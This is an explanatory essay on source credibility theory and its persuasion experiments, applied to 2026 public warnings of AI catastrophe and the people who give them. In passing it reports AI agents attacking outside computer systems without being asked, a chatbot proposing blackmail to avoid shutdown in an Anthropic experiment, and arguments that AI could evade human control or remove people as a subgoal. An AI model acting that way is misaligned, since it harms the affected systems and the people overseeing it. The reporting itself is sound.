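# Source credibility theory and warnings of AI catastrophe

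## What source credibility is, and who is warning about AI

Source credibility is how believable an audience finds the sender of a message. Source credibility theory is the part of persuasion research concerned with why the same message convinces more people when it comes from one sender than from another. Aristotle counted the speaker's character, *ethos*, among the three means of persuasion, but systematic experiments came much later. The psychologist Carl Hovland studied persuasion for the US War Department during the Second World War and then built a research program on opinion change at Yale University. Researchers in marketing, law, political science and public health have since taken up the theory.

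Warnings about artificial intelligence are a newer case for source credibility theory. An AI catastrophe warning is a public claim that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower very many people, or all of humanity. Some scientists, executives and campaigners now make such claims. Few members of the public can check these warnings for themselves, so their response may depend a good deal on who gives them.

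### Source, message and perception

The message is a claim and any arguments that come with it. The source, or messenger, is the person, group or machine to which the audience attributes the message. People may attribute the same message to different sources. On September 9, 2026, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC program *Newsnight* that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", and NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reported the exchange to readers in India. One of those readers might credit the figure to Hinton, the BBC, the website or the friend who sent the link.

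Credibility is an audience's perception of a source. Two people can watch the same interview with Hinton and rate his credibility in opposite ways, and both ratings count as data in the theory. No measurement of credibility can establish whether he is in fact well placed to know, because an audience may believe a charlatan or dismiss an obscure person who happens to be right.

Most researchers divide perceived credibility into at least two parts. Expertise is a source's perceived ability to know what is true, and trustworthiness is its perceived willingness to say what it believes. An audience may see one without the other, as when it thinks an executive is well informed but evasive, or a campaigner is sincere but poorly informed.

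### The standard experiment

The basic design keeps the message the same and varies its named author. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a professor's name makes a warning about AI more persuasive. Participants first rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They then all read the same article, but the researcher randomly assigns each participant a copy that names either a professor of computer science or a gossip columnist as its author. Afterwards they rate their agreement again. They also rate the author's expertise and trustworthiness, so that the researcher can check that the two names differed in credibility.

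Because both groups read the same text and were assigned at random, a reliable difference between their changes of opinion must come from the author's name. The researcher needs a third group, which reads the article with no author named, to learn whether the professor's name made the article more persuasive or the columnist's name made it less persuasive. The size of the difference also depends on which names are compared, and will probably be larger for a professor and a columnist than for two professors.

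Different experiments use different scales, so researchers convert their results to a common unit, the effect size d. It is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers scatter around their group's mean. Say the two groups began level, and after reading the article the professor's group averages 56 and the columnist's group 50, with a standard deviation of 20:

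d = (56 − 50) / 20 = 0.3

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. At a d of 0.3, the two groups overlap heavily. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the professor's version will agree more than a randomly chosen reader from the other group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the name had no effect. A d of 0.8 raises this only to about 71%.

### Who is giving the warnings

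According to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures, including the heads of the top US laboratories, signed a short joint statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By the autumn of 2026, the warnings came from several different kinds of people.

Company leaders are the oddest of them, because they warn about their own product. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry should improve its models more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was that a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) belonging to the rival company OpenAI had attacked outside computer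 systems, including those of the model repository Hugging Face, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, with worse to come after that. He did not ask for a halt, and in November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation with speed limits on self-improvement but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

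Staff have been blunter. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then for a few months at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. His post drew more than 115 million views, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that the risk from present models is low, and that he worries about a superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. In July, over 1,000 employees had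 already signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* responded to that request with proposals for domestic regulation.

The people warning about AI also include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, academics who did much of the early work on neural networks, the technique behind today's systems. Hinton left Google in 2023, has warned about AI repeatedly since, and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. A week after the *Newsnight* interview, he addressed a briefing for US senators. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) summarizes his argument that, without anyone intending harm, a system pursuing the goal it was given may derive subgoals that give it a reason to get people out of the way. Bengio told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that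 dangerous models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition found that current systems are not capable of taking control of humanity. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times, 2026) reports both statements, which are compatible because Bengio's warning concerns future systems.

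Authors and campaigners are a more mixed group. Eliezer Yudkowsky, cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that data centers in countries that break limits on computing power should face destruction by air strike. His book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, but gives no percentage probability.

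Other campaigners hire messengers whom the public already likes, as the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* described in April 2026. All the videos on the British nonprofit ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views, while one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required experienced creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode that ControlAI sponsored, said he takes the various views seriously but leans toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. Viewers of a sponsored video may therefore attribute its warning to a presenter who has doubts about it.

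AI systems can be messengers too. Someone who asks a chatbot about extinction may attribute its answer to the machine, to the company that trained it or to the people who wrote its training text. A machine's output can also serve as evidence in a human's message. In one Anthropic experiment, a chatbot produced text suggesting blackmail as a way to avoid a shutdown. YouTube creator Drew Spartz's video about the experiment flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a word he based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. The video then reached 10 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. For those viewers, the source was Spartz, or Anthropic behind him, and the chatbot was the subject.

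The prominent dissenters come from the same circles as the people giving the warnings. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called predictions of an AI apocalypse "complete nonsense" and saw "zero chance" that AI would end the world by 2030. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in an August 2026 manifesto that the concerns are overstated and that the larger danger is control of AI by a single company or government. An opinion column in Financial Express describes both positions. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton and Bengio, dismisses the percentages as gut feelings.

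### Two difficulties for the theory

In the standard experiment, the researcher can usually pick two authors whom nearly every participant will rank in the same order. Few such pairs exist for AI catastrophe, because people disagree about who the experts are. Even three men who shared a prize for work in the same field disagree about the danger. The Philadelphia Inquirer states that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species, while International Business Times presents five "leading AI experts" who consider extinction a serious prospect. Surveys of researchers cannot settle this by themselves, because someone must first decide whom to survey.

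Expertise is hard to judge here partly because the warning spans several subjects. Coxon knows how companies train large models and Huang knows the chips, but neither skill obviously extends to forecasting what a machine smarter than any human would do. No forecaster has a record of successful predictions about human extinction either. Hinton has said on CNN that anyone who puts a probability on such an outcome is making a wild guess. LeCun makes a similar complaint, but Hinton treats the uncertainty as a reason for caution.

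The other difficulty is that many of the messengers stand to gain or lose if people believe them. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, after an offering that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Two months earlier, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern was genuine, but objected that his company was winning the race whose pace he proposed to manage. Critics suspect that the warnings are marketing, or a bid for rules that keep out new competitors, which the warners dispute. The dissenters have interests too. Nvidia got $89 billion of its $96.2 billion revenue from data centers in the quarter to July 26, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026). A slower AI industry would presumably buy fewer chips.

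It is often unclear whether a speaker stands to gain or lose from a warning about AI. An industry-wide slowdown might reduce Anthropic's growth or preserve its lead. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his stock there would have vested, which looks like a sacrifice, yet he kept OpenAI shares that would probably lose value if governments acted on his warning. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) recounts that he told a Stanford audience in November that he liked money, was ridiculed online, and within days promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organizations. Listeners could see him as a man speaking against his own interest or as an activist about to fund his own cause. An experimenter who put Coxon's name on an article could not assume that participants would agree on what he stood to gain.

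Four accounts of credibility offer rival explanations of how audiences respond to messengers like these. In the account that grew out of Hovland's work at Yale, credibility consists of perceived expertise and perceived trustworthiness. A second account treats the messenger's name as a shortcut that sways people mostly when they are not weighing the arguments. The cultural cognition thesis holds that people regard someone as an expert when that person's views fit the values of their own group. By contrast, the theory of epistemic vigilance holds that people have mental capacities for guarding against misinformation, and so have good reasons for much of their trust and distrust. The accounts disagree about how much difference the messenger makes, who passes for an expert, and whether people who reject a warning doubt the warner's ability or intentions. They also disagree about whether a stake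 in the outcome discredits a warning, whether an attack on the messenger is a defense against the warning or a fair criticism, whether a warning that people first discounted can become more persuasive over time, and what changes when the messenger is a machine.

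## The first account: credibility is expertise plus trustworthiness

Hovland set out the Yale model with Irving Janis and Harold Kelley in *Communication and Persuasion* (1953). They divided credibility into two perceptions of the source, whom they called the communicator. "Expertness" is the extent to which an audience perceives the communicator as "a source of valid assertions". Trustworthiness is the audience's confidence in the communicator's "intent to communicate the assertions he considers most valid".

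The words "he considers" mean that a source can be trustworthy and still be wrong. A listener might say "I don't believe him" about both a sincere but poorly informed campaigner and a well-informed but evasive executive, but different things would change the listener's mind. Better credentials could help the campaigner but not the executive, whose knowledge nobody doubted.

In this account, a person can have expertise without a degree. The open textbook chapter *Credibility* gives the example of an eyewitness to a car crash, who has expertise about that crash without having studied collisions. Experience of this kind often comes with a reason for distrust. *Credibility* describes the Sicilian mafia trials of the 1990s, in which the key witnesses were former mafia members, so people accepted that they knew the facts but questioned their motives. Listeners face a milder form of this problem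 with AI companies, because the people who know most about an unreleased model usually work for the company that built it or have just left.

### The Hovland and Weiss experiment

The Yale group's best-known experiment appeared two years before the book, and textbooks often misdescribe it. The online chapter *persuasion and attitude change*, for instance, describes separate groups of readers, one of which read information from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* and another from a "Nobel Prize winning nuclear physicist". The physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who never won a Nobel Prize. Every student in the experiment read articles from four sources, two that most students trusted and two that most did not, so the *Pravda* and Oppenheimer groups were not separate throughout the experiment.

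Earlier studies of "prestige" showed people a statement with a name attached and asked whether they agreed, so people may have been reacting to the name as they answered. To avoid this problem, Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, named the source in the article participants read but left it out of the opinion questions.

Their participants were students in an advanced history course at Yale. The students first filled in what looked like a general opinion survey, with the four questions of interest scattered among many others. They also rated the trustworthiness of a long list of authors and publications. Five days later the senior experimenter came to the class as a guest lecturer and handed out booklets of four articles, which he presented as excerpts from recent newspapers and magazines. Each article came in two versions that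 used much the same facts to reach opposite conclusions, and the source was named at the end. Hovland and Weiss combined versions and sources in 24 different booklets, so that neither the text nor the side it took could explain a difference between sources. The students answered the opinion questions again right after reading and four weeks later.

The study collected some data from 223 students, but attendance was optional, and the main results come from the 61 who were present on all three occasions. Each of them read four articles, which gave 244 cases, half with a trusted source and half with a distrusted one. The table shows the share of students who rated each source trustworthy beforehand and the net change of opinion immediately after reading. Net change is the percentage of cases in which opinion moved toward the article's conclusion minus the percentage in which it moved away.

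| Question | Trusted source | Distrusted source | Net change, trusted | Net change, distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should stores go on selling antihistamines without a prescription? | *New England Journal of Biology and Medicine* (94.7%) | A mass-circulation pictorial magazine (5.9%) | 22.6% | 13.3% |
| Is a practicable atomic submarine possible now? | Oppenheimer (93.7%) | *Pravda* (1.3%) | 36.0% | 0.0% |
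| Is the steel industry to blame for the steel shortage? | *Bulletin of National Resources Planning Board* (80.9%) | An anti-labor newspaper columnist (17.0%) | 22.9% | −3.8% |
| Will television reduce the number of movie theaters by 1955? | *Fortune* (89.2%) | A movie-gossip columnist (21.2%) | 12.9% | 16.7% |
| All four | | | 23.0% | 6.6% |

The overall difference of 16.4 percentage points is unlikely to be chance (p < .01), but it rests on few cases, a net 28 out of 122 (23.0%) against 8 out of 122 (6.6%). The percentages show how often opinions moved, not how far. Because credibility is a perception, Hovland and Weiss also sorted the cases by each student's rating of the source instead of the labels they had assigned, and the result was similar (22.5% against 8.4%).

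Most of the difference came from the submarine and steel articles. On the future of movie theaters, the gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune*, by 5 net cases to 4. Perhaps students who doubted her honesty still thought she knew the movie business. We can't tell from the study, because Hovland and Weiss asked only about trustworthiness, not expertise. Students presumably thought Oppenheimer was both more expert and more trustworthy than *Pravda*. The experiment therefore shows that the source affected opinion, but not which of the two perceptions in the 1953 definition was responsible.

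The students learned about the same amount from sources they trusted and sources they distrusted, averaging 3.36 and 3.26 correct answers respectively on a four-question quiz about each article. Janis and Hovland later built this into their general account of persuasion in *An Overview of Persuasibility Research*, where they wrote that attention and comprehension determine what a person learns from a message, and that learning a message is not the same as accepting it. Hovland and Weiss described the typical reaction to a distrusted source as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it". Someone who rejects an executive's warning about AI may likewise be able to repeat the argument accurately.

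Students also judged the same article differently depending on its named source and their prior opinion. Among those who already agreed with the article, 71.7% considered its conclusion justified by the facts when it came from a trusted source, and 51.2% when it came from a distrusted one. Among those who had disagreed or had no opinion, the figures were 50.0% and 36.7%. Trust in the source therefore made about as much difference as prior agreement with the article.

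Hovland and Weiss acknowledged that, without a neutral source, they could not tell whether Oppenheimer's name had made an article more persuasive or *Pravda*'s name had made it less so. They were inclined to attribute the difference mainly to students' rejection of distrusted sources. If they were right, a campaign that recruits a famous scientist to warn about AI may be little more persuasive than an unsigned leaflet, and would do better to avoid messengers its audience distrusts. Four weeks later the gap between trusted and distrusted sources had nearly closed. This was an early instance of the sleeper effect, in which a message that people at first discounted becomes more persuasive over time.

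Hovland and Weiss were careful about how far their results apply. All the participants were college students, a captive audience who read whatever the lecturer gave them. Outside a classroom, people can decline to read a source they distrust. Hovland and Weiss had also chosen sources that could plausibly have argued either side. That would be hard to do with a well-known AI campaigner such as Yudkowsky, because many readers can already tell from his name what the article will conclude.

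### Further dimensions of credibility

Researchers soon asked whether two perceptions were enough to describe credibility. In a study published in 1969, David Berlo, James Lemert and Robert Mertz had people rate sources on many pairs of opposite adjectives, such as trained and untrained or bold and timid. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups scales whose ratings rise and fall together. If people who call a speaker "trained" also tend to call him "experienced", the method treats both ratings as signs of one underlying perception, or factor.

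Their ratings fell into three groups. Qualification was close to the Yale group's expertise. Safety overlapped with trustworthiness because it included honesty, but it also covered kindness and friendliness. Dynamism, meaning how bold and energetic a speaker seems, had no counterpart in the Yale definition.

James McCroskey, a communication researcher, produced several further lists. In a 1975 study of news sources, he and Thomas Jenson identified five dimensions: competence, character, sociability, composure and extroversion. In 1999 McCroskey and Jason Teven argued for restoring goodwill, which Aristotle had included in his account of the speaker but later researchers had mostly dropped or treated as part of trustworthiness. Goodwill is the perception that a speaker cares about the listener's interests. It differs from honesty, since a company leader could be truthful about a risk to the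 public while caring very little about the public. Some psychologists similarly distinguish warmth, a person's perceived good intentions, from competence, their perceived ability to act on those intentions.

Research on advertising extended the list. Roobina Ohanian published a scale in 1990 for rating celebrity endorsers on expertise, trustworthiness and attractiveness. *An examination of the relative effects of source expertise, trustworthiness, and likability* (O'Hara, Netemeyer and Burton, 1991) tested likability in place of attractiveness and found that expertise, trustworthiness and likability were distinct enough to measure separately. Likability is still not part of credibility, because a listener can find a YouTube presenter charming without believing the sponsored segment, or can go along with the presenter out of liking alone, without having formed any view of what the presenter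 knows.

The long list of dimensions led some researchers to doubt the method that produced it. Gary Cronkhite and Jo Liska argued in 1976 that the factors depend on which scales a researcher includes and which speakers people rate. A questionnaire with no adjectives about energy cannot yield a dynamism factor. Attractiveness is more likely to emerge from ratings of film stars than from ratings of government reports. Even expertise and trustworthiness could merge into one factor if a study included only respected doctors and notorious frauds, because every speaker who scored high on one would score high on the other. McCroskey and Jenson themselves cautioned against assuming that the existing scales work everywhere.

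Factor analysis also doesn't measure persuasion. It can show that people distinguish a speaker's boldness from his honesty, but it takes an experiment to find out whether boldness changes anyone's mind. The two Yale factors have a stronger logical basis than the others. Someone who accepts a claim on another person's word relies on that person to know the truth and to report it, and if either condition fails, the word is poor evidence. Composure and extroversion have no such role, although listeners may treat them as hints about what a speaker knows or whether he is lying.

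### When expertise and trustworthiness conflict

In 1980, Elliott McGinnies and Charles Ward varied expertise and trustworthiness separately to find out which matters more. They gave students in several countries a persuasive message and described its source as expert or inexpert and, independently, as trustworthy or untrustworthy. A source who was both expert and trustworthy changed opinions most, but trustworthiness had the greater effect, and a trustworthy source was persuasive with or without expertise. Joshua Wiener and John Mowen also separated the two factors in consumer research in 1986.

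A much smaller study found a similar preference. Lui and Standing (1989), in *Communicator credibility*, played 36 nuns the same message about AIDS and attributed it to a priest, a doctor or a neutral source. The nuns considered the priest significantly more believable than the doctor. But the priest also shares the nuns' religion, and perhaps their views on the sexual behavior that a message about AIDS might touch on. They may have believed him as much because of these shared values as because they thought him honest.

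Erdem and Swait's *Brand Credibility, Brand Consideration, and Choice* similarly found that trustworthiness affected which brands consumers considered and chose more than expertise did. Credibility as a whole mattered in every product category, and it mattered more where buyers were uncertain about what they were getting. Uncertainty is also high in the case of AI catastrophe, but shoppers who trust the wrong brand usually find out after the purchase, while no one would survive extinction to learn that they had trusted the wrong source.

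All this evidence favors trustworthiness, but the size of its advantage means little outside each study because it depends on how far apart the researcher sets the two levels of each factor. If an experiment compares a very honest person with a swindler, and a professor with a slightly less senior professor, trustworthiness will have the larger effect. Expertise would have the larger effect if the experiment instead compared two fairly honest people, one a professor and the other a child.

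### Adding or multiplying

Hovland, Janis and Kelley gave no formula for combining the two perceptions, and the choice of formula affects what the model predicts. Suppose an audience rates the head of an AI laboratory at 0.9 for expertise and 0.2 for trustworthiness, on scales from 0 to 1. If the factors add with equal weight, his credibility is their average:

(0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55

If they multiply, it is much lower:

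0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

The same audience rates a campaigner at 0.4 for expertise and 0.7 for trustworthiness. Adding gives her a credibility of 0.55, equal to his, but multiplying gives her 0.28, which is well above his.

The formulas also differ on how much the laboratory head would gain from proving his expertise or earning trust. If he proved himself a perfect expert, raising his expertise to 1.0, his credibility would rise to 0.60 under addition but only to 0.20 under multiplication. If he instead raised his trustworthiness from 0.2 to 0.4, perhaps by opening his laboratory to outside inspectors, his credibility would rise to 0.65 under addition and double to 0.36 under multiplication. Under multiplication, more proof of his technical knowledge would add almost nothing to his credibility until people trusted him.

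Asking people whether they believe the laboratory head or the campaigner cannot decide between the formulas, because addition also puts the campaigner ahead if trustworthiness counts for more than expertise. A better test is to compare how much credibility an expert and a non-expert lose when people trust them less. When trustworthiness falls from 0.7 to 0.2, equal-weight addition lowers everyone's credibility by 0.25. Multiplication lowers it by 0.45 for a person with expertise of 0.9, but by only 0.20 for a person with expertise of 0.4.

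In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) ran a test of this kind with used cars. They asked 121 students at the University of Illinois to judge what hypothetical cars were worth. The students saw a car's blue book value (a standard guide price), estimates from people who had inspected the car, or both. Each inspector was described as an ordinary driver, someone who had taken auto-shop classes or an expert mechanic, and as a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller or independent of both.

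Birnbaum and Stegner replaced trustworthiness with bias, which they defined as how far and in which direction people expect a source's reports to miss the truth. They defined expertise as how closely people expect the reports to track the truth. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms heavy is biased, but it tracks weight well, so its owner can correct the reading by subtracting two kilograms.

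The students seemed to treat the inspectors in this way. They first adjusted an inspector's estimate for his friendship with the buyer or seller, and then averaged it with whatever else they knew, giving it more weight if he was an expert. In the simplest version of the model, a car's judged value R is

R = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂(s₂ + b)) / (w₀ + w₁ + w₂)

Here s₀ is the student's starting impression of what such a car is worth, s₁ is the blue book value, s₂ is the inspector's estimate, and b is the correction for bias. The three w's are weights. w₂ multiplies both the estimate and the correction, and it grows with expertise, so bias should make more difference when the inspector is an expert.

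Birnbaum and Stegner found this. Their full model also let the weight depend on bias, and the values they fitted for students estimating a fair price show the effect. Take a car with a blue book value of $550. With no inspection, the model predicts that the students will judge a fair price to be about $537. An independent expert who says $700 raises their judgment to about $660, while an expert friend of the seller who says the same raises it to only $619. For an ordinary driver, the figures are $593 and $587. Friendship with the seller therefore reduces the expert's influence on the students' judgment by $41 and the ordinary driver's by about $6.

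This counts against simple addition, but it also doesn't fit the strictest version of multiplication, in which distrust cancels expertise entirely. The seller's expert friend still moved the judgment more than the independent driver did, so the students' suspicion only reduced his influence. They also knew which way to correct his estimate, since a seller's friend has an obvious reason to exaggerate a car's value. In a further experiment, students who judged on the buyer's behalf gave more weight to the lower of two estimates, and those on the seller's side gave more weight to the higher one. The two-factor model doesn't account for this effect of the students' own side, because it describes only the source.

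Listeners who distrust the laboratory head may disagree about which way to correct his estimate. Suppose he puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. A listener who suspects him of advertising how powerful his product is would assume the true figure is lower, while one who suspects him of protecting sales would assume it is higher. The second listener might come away more worried than if a trusted scientist had given the same number. The formulas that add or multiply would assign him the same low credibility in both cases, because they include how much people distrust him but not what they think he is hiding.

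## The second account: credibility is a shortcut for people who are not weighing the arguments

The Yale model describes how an audience sees a source, but not how hard the audience is thinking. By the 1970s, the findings on expertise were inconsistent. Experts were more persuasive than non-experts in some experiments, no more persuasive in others, and less persuasive in a few. Around 1980, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed the elaboration likelihood model, and Shelly Chaiken proposed the heuristic-systematic model. In both models, a source's credibility matters most to people who are not weighing the arguments, which could explain the mixed results.

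### The elaboration likelihood model

Elaboration is how much a person thinks about the arguments in a message. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) assumes that people want to hold correct opinions but cannot examine every message that reaches them. Their elaboration therefore ranges from no thought about the arguments to close scrutiny of every one. Petty and Cacioppo call persuasion near the high end of this range the central route and persuasion near the low end the peripheral route. On the peripheral route, people respond to peripheral cues, features of a message such as its author's title, which can persuade them without any thought about the arguments.

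Petty and Cacioppo compare the routes to two students taking a multiple-choice exam, one who knows the subject and works out each answer, and another who doesn't and guesses from the pattern of the answers so far. The guesser may be thinking hard, but about exams rather than the subject. Similarly, a listener can reason at length about a speaker and still be on the peripheral route. Someone who decides that Coxon must be right because he gave up Anthropic stock to speak out has drawn an inference about Coxon without examining whether AI is dangerous.

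How much a person elaborates depends on motivation and ability, and close scrutiny requires both. People are more motivated when the topic affects them, when they alone are responsible for judging the message, and when they generally enjoy thinking. They are more able when they have background knowledge, the message is clear, and they are free from distraction. Hearing a message more than once can also help. People who care about a topic but lack the knowledge to judge the arguments may, in Petty and Cacioppo's words, "be forced to rely on simple cues such as source credibility".

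People who have worked through the arguments connect their new opinion to other things they know, so it should last longer, stand up better to counterarguments and guide their behavior more. An opinion that rests on a cue should fade unless something, such as repeated advertising, keeps reminding people of the cue.

A source's role depends on how carefully people are weighing the arguments. When elaboration is low, the source is a cue, and people accept a claim because an expert made it. When elaboration is moderate, people aren't sure whether a message deserves their effort, and the source can help them decide. Kruglanski and Thompson's *Persuasion by a Single Route* (1999) summarizes an experiment in which readers examined the arguments more carefully when they came from a socially attractive person. As a result, the attractive source made strong arguments more persuasive but weak ones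 less persuasive.

When people weigh the arguments carefully (high elaboration), the source's name should count for little by itself. The source can still matter as evidence, as when a model with good skin advertises a skin cream. It can also bias how people judge the arguments, by making favorable or unfavorable thoughts come more easily.

### The heuristic-systematic model

Chaiken (1980) made a similar division in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message Cues in Persuasion*. People using systematic processing evaluate the arguments carefully, while those using heuristic processing apply a simple rule from experience, such as that experts are usually right or that people tend to agree with people they like. These rules save effort but sometimes give the wrong answer. Chaiken therefore expected people to think systematically when being right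 matters more to them than saving effort.

A later version of the model added a sufficiency principle, which says that people keep thinking until they are as confident as they want to be. In an experiment by Maheswaran and Chaiken, participants with an important task thought carefully regardless of what they read. Those with an unimportant task did so only when the message clashed with what they had been led to expect. So even an indifferent reader may start weighing the arguments if a familiar rule of thumb stops giving a clear answer.

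The heuristic-systematic model puts more emphasis on the possibility that people use both kinds of processing at once. Suppose a careful reader who generally trusts professors reads an article by one. If the article is full of obvious errors, they will outweigh the reader's trust in professors, an effect Chaiken and her colleagues called attenuation. If the article is clearly good, the professor's name and the arguments may each make it more persuasive (additivity). If the article could be read either way, the name may influence how the reader interprets the arguments (bias). Bias matters most for AI warnings, because it would let the source affect people who are reading carefully.

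### Testing the models

Chaiken's first experiment varied the speaker's likability instead of his credibility, though the students also rated the likable speaker as more expert and trustworthy. The main analysis included 183 students. They read an interview with a university administrator who had praised or insulted undergraduates. He then gave two or six arguments that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night, or that the university should switch to a trimester system. Some students expected to discuss his topic at a later session, while others expected to discuss something else.

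Among students who expected to discuss a different topic, opinions moved 2.59 points on a 15-point scale toward the likable administrator's position and 1.18 points toward the unlikable one's. Among those who expected to discuss his topic, opinions moved 2.48 and 1.88 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These students responded instead to the number of arguments. About ten days later, an experimenter posing as a campus pollster telephoned both groups. The first group's movement toward the likable administrator had shrunk from 2.59 to 1.65 points, while the second group's had not shrunk.

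This support for the model is weaker than it looks, because an effect that is significant in one group and not in another may still be the same size in both. When Chaiken tested directly whether likability mattered more to the less involved students, the result was not significant (p = .25), and neither was the corresponding test for the number of arguments (p = .24).

Her second experiment gave clearer results. Eighty students in Toronto read that the trimester system might start either in 1981, when it would affect them more, or in 1985. They got either one argument from a likable speaker or five from an unlikable one. With the later date, the likable speaker moved opinions 4.68 points and the unlikable one 2.18. With the earlier date, the unlikable speaker moved them more, by 3.73 points compared with 2.78. This time the date significantly changed the gap between the speakers, although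 the gap with the earlier date was not significant by itself.

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, found a weakness in Chaiken's method. A reader can notice that a message has many arguments without considering whether any of them is good, so the number of arguments could be a peripheral cue. Petty and his colleagues therefore kept the number at eight and varied the quality. In a pretest, the strong arguments had prompted mostly favorable thoughts and the weak ones mostly objections. "Strong" and "weak" in this research describe how people react to an argument, not necessarily whether it is sound.

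In the experiment, 145 students at the University of Missouri each heard a recording proposing that all seniors be required to pass an exam in their major to graduate. Half learned that the exam might start the following year, and half that it might start in ten years, long after they had left. The experimenters attributed the proposal either to a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or to a high school class. The table shows the average attitude in each of the eight conditions, in standard deviations. Higher numbers mean more support.

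| Start of exam and quality of arguments | Princeton professor's commission | High school class |
|---|---|---|
| Next year, strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year, weak | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years, strong | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years, weak | 0.25 | −0.64 |

The commission's name raised support by an average of about 0.1 among students who might have to take the exam and about 0.7 among those who would be gone by then. Strong arguments raised it by 1.1 in the first group and about 0.3 in the second. Both differences between the groups were statistically significant, but the difference in the effect of expertise only just passed the usual threshold (p < .05), with about 18 students in each condition. In a later meta-analysis of many such experiments, the pattern appeared only under narrower conditions.

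Petty and colleagues also surveyed 18 students who had heard no recording, and they averaged −0.18. This baseline could help show whether credible sources add persuasion or distrusted ones reduce it, a question Hovland and Weiss left open. In the ten-year condition with weak arguments, students averaged 0.43 above the baseline when the source was the commission and 0.46 below it when the source was the high school class, which would suggest that both effects occur. But neither difference was significant, and the researchers had surveyed the baseline group about two years after the main experiment.

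Arguments can also affect how credible their source seems. The students rated how qualified the author was on an 11-point scale. Attributing the proposal to the commission instead of the high school class raised the rating from 5.7 to 6.8, but giving strong arguments instead of weak ones raised it from 4.9 to 7.6. The students seem to have judged the author's expertise more by the arguments than by the credentials. *On the Interplay between Heuristic and Systematic Processes in Persuasion* suggests that people sometimes weigh the arguments first, infer from them that the author is an expert, and then accept the conclusion because an expert reached it. An unknown campaigner could come to seem like an expert in this way.

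### Ambiguous arguments

The Missouri students heard arguments that were fairly clearly good or bad. Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, added ambiguous arguments, which could be taken either way. Their participants read a description of an answering machine, the XT-100, that contained strong, weak or ambiguous arguments. The description came either from *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products independently, or from a brochure by the discount store Kmart. The researchers also made the task seem important to some participants and unimportant to others, which gave twelve conditions.

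When the task seemed unimportant, only the source affected attitudes, however good or bad the arguments were. When it seemed important and the arguments were clear, careful thought about them could cancel the source's effect entirely. When the task seemed important but the arguments were ambiguous, the source mattered again. Chaiken and Maheswaran analyzed participants' thoughts about the arguments and found that this was partly because participants who considered the arguments carefully thought more favorably of them when the source was credible.

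*The role of mood and message ambiguity in the interplay of heuristic and systematic processing* (1994) reports a related effect. The experimenters put students into a happy or sad mood, then gave them a message from a highly credible source. When the arguments were ambiguous, the source influenced the sad students more than the happy ones and biased the sad students' thoughts about the message. A warning of extinction may well sadden its readers, but these students were already sad when they began to read, so it is unclear whether a depressing message would have the same effect.

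### How a credible source can strengthen doubts

A credible source can help a message or make little difference, but it can also make the message less persuasive. The explanation depends on when people learn who the source is. According to the self-validation hypothesis, people's thoughts about a message affect their attitudes more when they are confident in those thoughts. Readers who learn afterwards that a text came from a reliable source can assume that its facts were right, and so can feel surer of what they concluded from them, even if they concluded that the message was wrong.

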